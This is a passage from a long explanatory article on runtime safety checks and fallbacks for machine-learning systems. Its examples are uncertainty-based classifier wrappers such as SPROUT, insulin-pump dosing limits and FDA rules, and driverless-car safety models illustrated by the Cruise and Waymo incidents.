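If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 5, the total loss is about 12,300 for the model alone, 4,400 with the output check and 3,500 with the wrapper. The wrapper has the lowest total even though most of its interventions are needless. If a referral counts as 20, the total is about 7,100 with the wrapper and 5,800 with the output check. The two totals are equal when a referral counts as about 11, so the better check depends on how busy the people receiving the cases are.

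Withholding answers can lose many more correct ones when the inputs are images. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the image classifier AlexNet was wrong 40.8 percent of the time. A wrapper cut this to 13.9 percent, but it withheld more than half of all answers, and correct answers fell from 59.2 to 33.7 percent. An output check only roughly halved the errors, but kept correct answers at 50.8 percent.

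In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a longer article published in 2025, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues also test recovery blocks, which lose fewer answers by running a series of classifiers in turn until one gives an answer that passes its check. They recommend recovery blocks when accuracy matters most, and input checks when the system can tolerate more missing answers. But each extra classifier is another chance for a wrong answer to pass, which is the same problem that retries had in the aircraft research.

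### SPROUT: combining nine measures of doubt

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, a wrapper that does not need access to the model's internals. SPROUT calculates nine measures of uncertainty, some of them in several versions, and passes them to a random forest of 30 trees. The forest's output determines whether SPROUT releases the answer. The table groups the measures and shows how much each group contributed to the forest's output.

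| What the measures examine | Example | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other classifiers | Do models trained on different parts of the data choose the same label? | 87% |
| The stated probabilities | Is the highest probability low? | 6% |
| How familiar the input is | Are its values outside their usual ranges? | 5% |
| A separate estimate of the probabilities | What does a simple statistical model predict? | 1% |
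| Similar inputs | Does the model give them the same label? | Under 1% |

The stated probabilities contributed little once the forest had comparisons between the model and others. These comparisons, like those among the ten networks in the BCOOLER cooling trial, do not reveal a mistake that all the models make.

Zoppi and colleagues trained the forest on more than 13 million examples, produced by running eight classifiers on 29 datasets. They tested it on 1.8 million examples from four other datasets, covering network attacks, fingerprint data and handwritten digits. The forest learns only from measures of doubt, so it can work on a new task, though most of the measures still need training data from that task.

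The best result was for logistic regression on SDN20, a set of network attacks. The model alone was wrong 22.63 percent of the time. SPROUT withheld 22.64 percent of the model's answers, including all the wrong ones, so it lost almost no right answers. The trade-off was less favourable for a decision tree on another set, UNSW. SPROUT halved the tree's errors from 14.8 to 7.4 percent, but right answers also fell from 85.2 to 80.2 percent. About 40 percent of the answers it withheld had been right.

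*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers, and again reports that SPROUT caught every error in some cases. *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) also finds that combining several tests of uncertainty gives a good balance between accuracy, referrals and cost. However, the extra measures made classification with SPROUT four to five times slower in the Florence group's experiments, which could rule it out for a system that has to respond within milliseconds.

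All these results come from stored datasets. They show how many errors a check can catch, but not whether a train or a hospital could cope when a classifier declines to answer.

### Why confidence does not stop an attacker

Ordinary errors often occur on inputs where two labels are almost equally likely, so a low probability is a useful warning. But an attacker can avoid those inputs. Because the label and its probability come from the same calculation, someone who can search for an input that produces the wrong label can also search for one that produces it with high probability.

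Conformal prediction does not solve this, because an input designed to fool the model does not resemble the old cases in the way the guarantee requires. Combining several measures makes the attacker's search harder, but an attacker who can submit many inputs and see which ones the gate withholds can keep trying until one passes. In their 2025 article, Khokhar and colleagues write that many defences against such attacks exist but none has yet proved effective in use. The datasets used to test SPROUT include attacks on networks, but detecting those attacks does not show that the detector can resist an attack on itself.

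An attacker may also want the gate to withhold answers, since a flood of odd inputs could stop a train repeatedly or overwhelm reviewers with referrals. Requiring a separate source of evidence is a stronger safeguard than relying on the model's confidence. If a sensor in the rails must also show that the track is clear, a misleading camera image is not enough to let the train proceed.

### The people who receive the cases

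Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to each referral, but the actual loss depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a referral takes up doctor's time worth 5 units, and each error carries a loss of 100. If the doctor is wrong in 2 percent of referred cases, the expected loss per referral rises from 5 to 7, and the threshold for accepting the classifier's label falls from 0.95 to 0.93. If the doctor is rushed and wrong in 10 percent of them, the expected loss is 15 and the threshold falls to 0.85. The gate should then accept more doubtful labels, because referring them has become a worse option.

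Even a modest number of referrals can leave reviewers rushed. If a clinic takes 1,000 scans a day and its gate withholds 245, as the wrapper did on the network data, reviewing those scans at three minutes each takes more than 12 hours. Two doctors with four hours each can read 160. Either the backlog grows by 85 scans a day or the doctors spend less than two minutes on each scan. The doctors also need the scan itself, earlier scans for comparison and the reason for the referral, because the model's label and a probability alone give them little basis for disagreeing with it.

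*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women in routine breast screening at 12 sites in Germany. The software marked scans as normal when its confidence was high and left less certain ones unmarked. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the software never closed a case by itself.

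With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back for further tests. Alerts appeared on only about 15 of every 1,000 scans, which left time to consider each one. The radiologists accepted about a quarter of the alerts, which led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. They chose when to use the software, so part of the difference in detection may reflect which scans they used it for. The study also does not show how they would have coped with 245 alerts per 1,000 scans, or without a second reader.

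## Insulin pumps: limits where no default dose is harmless

A hospital classifier can refer a doubtful scan to a doctor, but an insulin pump has to choose a dose every few minutes, day and night, usually with no doctor present. Delivering no insulin is one of the choices, and it can also harm the patient.

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose (sugar) from the blood. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, an algorithm sets the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

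According to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), a dose of insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, and nothing can remove it from the body once the pump has delivered it. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little can kill within days.

Switching off is therefore safe only for a while. Even someone who eats nothing needs a slow supply of insulin, called the basal rate, because the body keeps releasing glucose. The other fallback is to deliver a basal rate that the patient and doctor have set in advance. This can go on for much longer, but it does not cover meals, and it adds to the insulin already in the body. Stopping is better if the algorithm has just given a large overdose, while the preset rate is better if it has given too little for several hours. The system may be unable to detect which error it has made when it has to choose between them.

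Both fallbacks also lose the benefits of automation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials in which automated delivery raised the time people spent in the target range by about 12 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day.

### Six layers between the sensor and the body

No single limit covers both dangers, so designers combine several. The table lists common ones, roughly in the order in which they act.

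| Layer | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check on the sensor | Missing readings and impossible jumps | A slow drift away from the true value |
| Cap on each dose | One very large dose | Many smaller doses in a row |
| Allowance for insulin still active | New doses piled on earlier ones that have yet to act | A wrong estimate of how fast this person absorbs insulin |
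| Suspension when low glucose is predicted | A fall that the sensor shows | A fall hidden by a false high reading |
| Time limit on automatic mode | A controller stuck at its highest or lowest rate | Harm done before the time runs out |
| Preset basal rate with an alarm | Loss of the sensor or the controller | An earlier overdose, or a user who sleeps through the alarm |

The allowance for active insulin matters because of the delay. Let *G* be the glucose reading, *T* the target, *F* the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes, and *I* the number of units still active. A simple correction dose is

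(*G* − *T*)/*F* − *I*.

Without the last term, an algorithm that detects no change after five minutes would repeat the dose. The pump cannot measure *I*, so software estimates it from past doses. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* also puts a fixed ceiling on the estimate. When active insulin gets too close to the ceiling, a safety layer outside the controller changes the glucose target so that the controller suspends delivery.

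OpenAPS, an open-source design, also stops insulin completely when glucose is below a set threshold and either falling or not rising fast enough. Delivery resumes as glucose recovers, which suits a treatment that can be safely stopped only for a limited time.

Losing the sensor calls for a different response. According to the clearance summary published by Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 pump enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. It then delivers no more than the preset basal rate until a valid reading arrives, when it returns to full automation. In GlucOS, the system that Venugopalan and colleagues built, each command sets the pump's rate for only 30 minutes, so a crashed controller cannot leave a high rate running all night. When a command expires, the pump should return to the basal rate rather than stop delivering insulin.

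### An invented example: a false high reading

Suppose a person's glucose is steady at the target of 120 mg/dL, their basal rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. They have just replaced their sensor, and the new one wrongly reads 320. The plausibility check accepts the reading because there is no recent one to compare it with. A learned model then outputs a dose of (320 − 120)/40 = 5 units, which is enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL when the actual level is only 120.

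A cap of 1.5 units per dose reduces the first dose, but the sensor still shows 320 five minutes later. The model subtracts the active insulin and calculates a dose of 3.5 units, which the cap reduces to 1.5. The pump delivers another 1.5 units at the third reading and 0.5 at the fourth, so the person receives all 5 units within 15 minutes. The cap delays the insulin without reducing the total, and subtracting active insulin only prevents the total from exceeding 5 units.

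A ceiling of 2 units on active insulin works better. The pump gives correction doses of 1.5 units and then 0.5, and stops until the body has used up some of the insulin. Two units can still lower glucose to 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The pump also resumes dosing whenever active insulin falls below the ceiling, for as long as the false reading lasts, so the design needs a limit on the total dose over several hours too. Suspension for low glucose doesn't help here because it relies on the same sensor that reads 320.

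Suppose an alarm sounds when the pump reaches the ceiling, five minutes after the first dose. Most of the insulin has not acted yet. The person pricks a finger, and a separate meter shows about 120. They turn off automatic dosing, eat some sugar and stop the basal rate for two hours, which withholds 2 units, the amount the pump gave by mistake. They can do this only if the alarm wakes them or they are already awake.

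Sensors can also read too low. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, a trial with 18 participants, reports a sensor that read 75 to 175 mg/dL below the finger-prick value on two consecutive checks. With an error of 150 mg/dL, a person at 200 would appear to be at 50. Caps on insulin don't protect against this error, and the low-glucose layer adds to the harm by stopping delivery to someone who needs more insulin.

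### Limiting a learned model by its distance from a simple one

A fixed cap on insulin must be high enough for large meals, so it is loose for the rest of the day. Venugopalan and colleagues found an adaptive limit. They reason that all correct dosing algorithms deliver about the same total over a long enough period, because food and the glucose the body produces determine how much insulin a person needs. A good learned model differs mainly in timing, for instance by dosing before a meal raises the glucose reading.

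GlucOS runs two models on each new reading. One is a neural network that predicts meals. The other is a simple controller that responds only to the glucose already measured and the insulin already given. The gate adds up the difference between their doses over the past three hours and lets the network run ahead by no more than three hours' worth of basal insulin. If *m*ᵢ is the network's dose at step *i*, *s*ᵢ the simple controller's dose and *b* the basal insulin for one hour, the condition is roughly

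∑(*m*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ) ≤ 3*b*,

summed over the last 36 five-minute steps. Once the network has used up its allowance, the gate clamps its doses.

The three hours have a physiological basis. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose will use up the early insulin over the next three hours, provided the system delivers correspondingly less insulin during that time. For the person in the example, the limit is 3 units. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose could still fall too low in the meantime, because insulin may act faster than the body replaces the glucose.

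The simple controller's core dosing function has 25 lines of code, and the researchers proved it correct. The equivalent function in OpenAPS has 1,192 lines and 63 inputs and settings. The network sits outside the trusted part of the system, so users can replace it without rewriting the safety checks.

The design has one large gap because both models use the same sensor. If it falsely showed 320, both models would output a large dose and the gate would not intervene. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor and pump hardware are sound and list attacks on them as a separate problem. They do consider an attacker who tries to mislead the network by serving someone meals with carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate.

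Another of their checks compares how glucose should respond to the insulin with the readings that follow. This might reveal a bad sensor indirectly, but only after the insulin is in the body. If 2 units should have lowered glucose and the sensor still shows 320 an hour later, something is wrong with the sensor, the pump or the assumptions about the person.

Seven people used GlucOS in daily life. The network did better than the simple controller in simulation and in one person's real-world dosing. These results are encouraging, but they are too little evidence to show how often the limits would fail.

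### Replacing a predictive controller with a neural network

Researchers at the University of Virginia took a more cautious approach and trained a network to copy an existing controller. That controller uses model predictive control. Every five minutes, it forecasts how glucose would respond to different sequences of doses, finds the best sequence that meets its constraints, and delivers only the first dose. The search can take an unpredictable number of steps, which is a problem for a small, battery-powered chip, while the network computes its answer in a fixed number.

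Boris Kovatchev and colleagues compared the neural network with the original controller in a trial published in 2024. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) quotes Kovatchev calling it the first clinical trial in which an extensively trained neural network delivered insulin automatically. The network had learned from about 4.5 million simulated days. Fifteen adults each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with each system, in random order. The results below come from *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026).

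| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

Given identical inputs, the two differed by a tiny average of 0.031 units an hour, though an average can hide a rare large difference. No adverse events occurred, but the 15 sessions with the network total only 300 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with an adverse event every 100 hours, or about every four days of use.

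A copy loses one property of the original. The search only considers doses that meet the constraints, whereas a network learns to make its average error small and may exceed a limit in a situation it has seldom seen. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, reduce this risk by choosing the training examples carefully. They treat two situations as near-duplicates if both the states *x* and the controller's doses *u* are close, measured by

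(*x*₁ − *x*₂)ᵀ*S*ₓ(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)ᵀ*S*ᵤ(*u*₁ − *u*₂),

where *S*ₓ and *S*ᵤ are weights. A new example goes into the training set only if it is far enough from all the others.

Suppose glucose is the only variable, the difference between two examples is measured as (glucose difference/10)² + (dose difference/0.1)², and only examples at least 1 apart are kept. Where the dose does not change, the examples are 10 mg/dL apart. Where the dose rises by 0.02 units for each mg/dL, they are about 4.5 mg/dL apart. The training data therefore contain more examples where a small change in glucose has a larger effect on the dose, and common situations do not crowd out rare ones. Castillo and colleagues report a fourfold improvement in accuracy, and two of the resulting networks received regulatory clearance for clinical testing.

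Better data still gives no guarantee for every input. One way to restore the constraints is to add a last step that moves the network's output to the nearest permitted dose, as a robot's safety filter does with a speed. Another is to add a supervisor that does not depend on the network. Kovatchev and colleagues call for external safety supervision of such networks. In 2009, Kovatchev helped propose a layer of this kind, a module between the controller and the pump that may override a dose only to reduce it. That rule protects against overdoses, but the alarms and the user must catch underdoses.

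Kovatchev also hopes that the networks will later learn from the people who wear the pumps. The networks would then be meant to depart from the old controller, so agreement with it would be a poor test of their doses. The safety argument would have to rely more on the outer limits.

### Learned dosing in later trials

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), by Pryor and colleagues, tested a smaller network outside the hotel. The network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the earlier version. Six adults used it for a week of ordinary life and spent another week on their usual treatment. With the network, their glucose was in range 67.7 percent of the time when they did not announce meals and 70.5 percent when they gave a simple signal at mealtimes. It was below 70 mg/dL about 1.6 percent of the time.

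Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99 percent of the network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original controller's, and that the two controllers' doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. For the person in the example, 0.0317 units would change glucose by little more than 1 mg/dL. But at one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent comes to about three doses a day, and a dose cap has to catch those.

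Jacobs and colleagues also used machine learning in the safety layer, giving two exercise-aware systems the same neural network to predict low glucose and suspend insulin. Over 76 hours, participants' glucose was below range 0.96 percent of the time with one system and 1.30 percent with the other, with no adverse events. Both systems used the network, so the trial did not test whether it worked better than a fixed threshold.

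Few trials report how often a limit intervenes. One exception is a trial of PEPPER, an adaptive adviser for mealtime doses, in which safety limits restricted a median of 5 percent of recommendations, or about one every five days at four meals a day. It is unknown how many of these restrictions were needless. PEPPER did not significantly improve time in range compared with a standard calculator, and the trial ended early.

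More ambitious controllers learn dosing by trial and error, so far mostly on simulated patients. The controller in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses only the past hour of glucose readings and corrects doses outside a safe range. These readings give only indirect evidence of insulin delivered three hours earlier, so adding a separate estimate of active insulin would be sensible. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) combine a learned controller with a limiter based on model predictive control, which keeps the conventional method as a safeguard on the learned one.

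### What the FDA requires

In the United States, dosing algorithms of this kind come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2019 it created a device category for software that calculates doses and commands a separate pump, after the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care applied for approval of its Control-IQ algorithm. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the special controls, the conditions that every such product must meet. Several of them concern the trust boundaries between the devices:

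- Therapy must stay safe when communication fails, and also when it comes back.
- The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- It may take glucose readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for such use or judged suitable.
- It must keep a record of its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
- The manufacturer must supply clinical data from realistic use, a study showing that users can operate the device safely, and an analysis tracing every hazard to a tested control.

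The order sets no maximum dose and does not require a gate separate from the algorithm. A single maximum would be hard to justify, since a safe dose for an adult could kill a small child. Manufacturers must show that their own limits are adequate, and the FDA decides whether it agrees. The same conditions apply whether the algorithm is a neural network or a short set of rules.

Manufacturers can also get a protective layer cleared separately. The FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's software for predicted low glucose. Risk remains after clearance. MobiHealthNews quotes the FDA as warning that wrong calculations, delays, lost connections and security flaws could still lead to dangerous doses.

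### When the layers failed

Tandem's pumps have since shown how this can happen in conventional software, without a neural network. In February 2025 the company began a recall over the way its Control-IQ+ software handled gaps in sensor data. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the pump could calculate the wrong trend and deliver too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The special controls specifically mention this situation, in which a connection returns after an interruption. A check on individual readings would miss the error, because every reading could be correct even when the trend calculated between them was wrong.

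The remedy was to turn off Control-IQ+ and let the pump follow its preset profile. The pump could not detect when this fallback was needed, so Tandem had to phone its customers. In August 2025 the company started another recall because a defect could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose when the pump was paired with a particular sensor (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, 2025).

A fault in a protective stop on some Tandem Mobi pumps did more harm. Insulin pumps check for occlusions, which are blockages that keep insulin from reaching the body. The affected pumps reported blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault by October 28, 2026. This count comes without the number of pumps or real blockages, so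 it does not give a failure rate, but it does show that an unnecessary stop can injure people.

Like some aircraft backups, this stop is latched, so it stays in force until someone has looked into the problem. An aircraft backup keeps flying the aircraft during that time, but a suspended pump delivers no insulin. The pump could instead retry the basal rate after a few minutes and test for the blockage again, but insulin held up behind a real blockage might all arrive at once when it clears. A louder alarm avoids that risk but still depends on someone waking up.

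In an earlier fault, Mobi pumps wrongly detected a motor failure. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* tells affected users to switch to the backup insulin delivery method their doctor prescribed and to check their blood sugar regularly. For many people, the backup is an insulin pen or syringe, and they work out the dose themselves.

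## Driverless cars: when stopping is not safe

Going without insulin is safe for a while, but stopping a car can be dangerous because other drivers can run into it, and it can block an ambulance or pin somebody to the road. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what has just happened, which its software has to work out from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses).

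### A formal space for driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define mathematically what a careful driver may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They want the car never to cause a crash and to be able to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not try to rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent other cars from hitting it.

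RSS starts from five rules. Do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap between two cars in a lane is

*v*rear*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*rear + *aρ*)²/2*b*min − *v*front²/2*b*max,

or zero if that is negative. Here *v*rear and *v*front are the speeds of the following car and the car ahead, and *ρ* is the following car's response time. During that time it may accelerate by at most *a*, and afterwards it must brake by at least *b*min. The car ahead may brake by at most *b*max. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

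If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the following car has *ρ* seconds to respond. It must then brake by at least *b*min until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. In a head-on approach both cars have to brake, so with the same numbers the minimum gap is about 131 m.

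RSS works with any method of choosing actions, so it can serve as the gate for a learned model. It also avoids one problem that robots have, in which two limits together rule out every command. In a single lane, each car ahead sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave out any duty to speed up for a car approaching from behind, because it could conflict with the duty to brake.

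### Who chooses the numbers

The proof holds for any parameter values, but the values determine how much traffic a road can carry. The table gives the minimum gap at 20 m/s and the resulting traffic flow if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly that gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The values above | 40 m | 1,590 |
| The following car can brake at 6 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
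| The following car takes 1.5 s to respond | 73 m | 920 |
| A wet road halves both braking values | 71 m | 950 |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

The following car cannot measure the brakes of the car ahead, so *b*max is always an assumption. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25. In the worst case, the following car is then 5 m short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the car ahead at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming a higher *b*max would prevent this but widen every gap. At the extreme, a car would have to treat all moving traffic ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally.

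They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, since these define what one driver may assume about another. This seems right, because a company that chose its own values could assume that other drivers brake gently and let its cars follow them closely, and its proof would still be valid. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the definition, because a car that kept the required gap would not be to blame for a crash.

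### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually falls back to a minimal risk condition. Despite its name, this may not be the safest option available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE J3016, the document that defines the term, does not claim to cover safety.

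Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had several ways to reach this condition. The investigation that Cruise (2024) published after a serious crash lists five levels of fault:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
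| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of junctions and other risky places |
| 5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The design was fail-operational at the lower levels, because a car that can still drive does less harm by stopping at the kerb than in the middle of a junction. Under a separate procedure for collisions, the car made an emergency stop after a severe one and moved to the outermost lane before stopping after a milder one. Moving over first is sensible when, for example, another car has scraped a door on a busy road.

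### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

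The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for the investigation, traced this second movement to two errors and showed why the software did not detect them in time.

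| What the software registered | What was true | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An impact on the side of the car | The front of the car had hit her | The car chose to change position instead of making an emergency stop |
| A position outside the permitted stopping area | The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong | The car drove forward |
| No person near the car | She was under it, with her legs in view of a camera | The car kept going |

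Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for detecting collisions could pick up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car, and this error affected its choice of fallback. It also failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference to the choice because the collision procedure treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

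The car would probably have stayed still if the software had either recognized the frontal impact, which required an emergency stop, or used a correct map, which would have shown that the car didn't need to move. The fallback did harm because the software, relying on faulty information, moved the car out of the safest state available.

A different check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response that stopped the car. Without that response, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 m). The check was meant to detect faults in the car, but because it used wheel sensors, it did not depend on the object tracking that had lost her.

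Exponent found no broken hardware and no software faults that could have contributed. Koopman calls the problem functional insufficiency, meaning the design could not handle the situation even though its parts worked as intended. A monitor that checks only for broken parts would miss this kind of failure.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided the first impact. According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in its lane, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car would still have avoided her if it had responded immediately. He also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was crossing its lane. It did so because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A gate could enforce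 a rule against accelerating towards a person on a crossing, whatever the model predicts.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath the car, is clear. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that a safety driver on board could also have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted the car to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking streets.

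### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars send requests for human confirmation in some uncertain situations. On Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, this led to the kind of obstruction that critics of robotaxis had complained about. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

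Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. During a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes sends a request to confirm that its choice is safe, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

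Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars would cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

Information about outages is useful because it comes from outside the car. A signal that looks dark may actually be lit, with the cameras failing to detect the light, and a report of a power cut makes that less likely. But when cars send fewer requests, staff also check fewer of their decisions. Waymo did not say how often its staff had overruled a car at a dark signal, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the requests were unnecessary.

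The right default depends on what could happen if the car moves. After hitting a person, a car should wait for an answer however long it takes, because moving could kill them. At a traffic light that is out, the car can follow an ordinary traffic rule, and waiting in the junction is itself dangerous.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each asks for help once every 20 hours, which makes 50 requests an hour. Five staff who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 600 an hour, twelve times the usual number. Then the power fails, and every moving car starts asking once an hour. Requests arrive faster than the staff can answer, so a queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 600 cars are moving and 400 are standing still, each for about 40 minutes.

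Tests on one car would not reveal this, because the staff would answer that car immediately. Having enough staff to handle faults that occur independently doesn't help much either, because a power cut, a storm or a bad update affects many cars at the same time, and cars with the same software respond in the same way.

Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and remote staff deal with each car separately. The Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." In the same story, Koopman and another expert, Cummings, call for extra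 permit requirements once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

Waymo had similar trouble in 2026, as it expanded to 15 US cities and its cars met situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. An electric car can wait in traffic only while its charge lasts, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

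On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance based on the forecast, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Withdrawing cars early is a fallback for the whole fleet and works best before individual cars need fallbacks of their own, but it does not protect cars that are still on the road when the water rises.

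A day earlier, state regulators had barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The ban removes freeways from the space in which the cars may act. A stopped car is in particular danger there because the traffic behind it is fast.

### A gate that shares the model's perception

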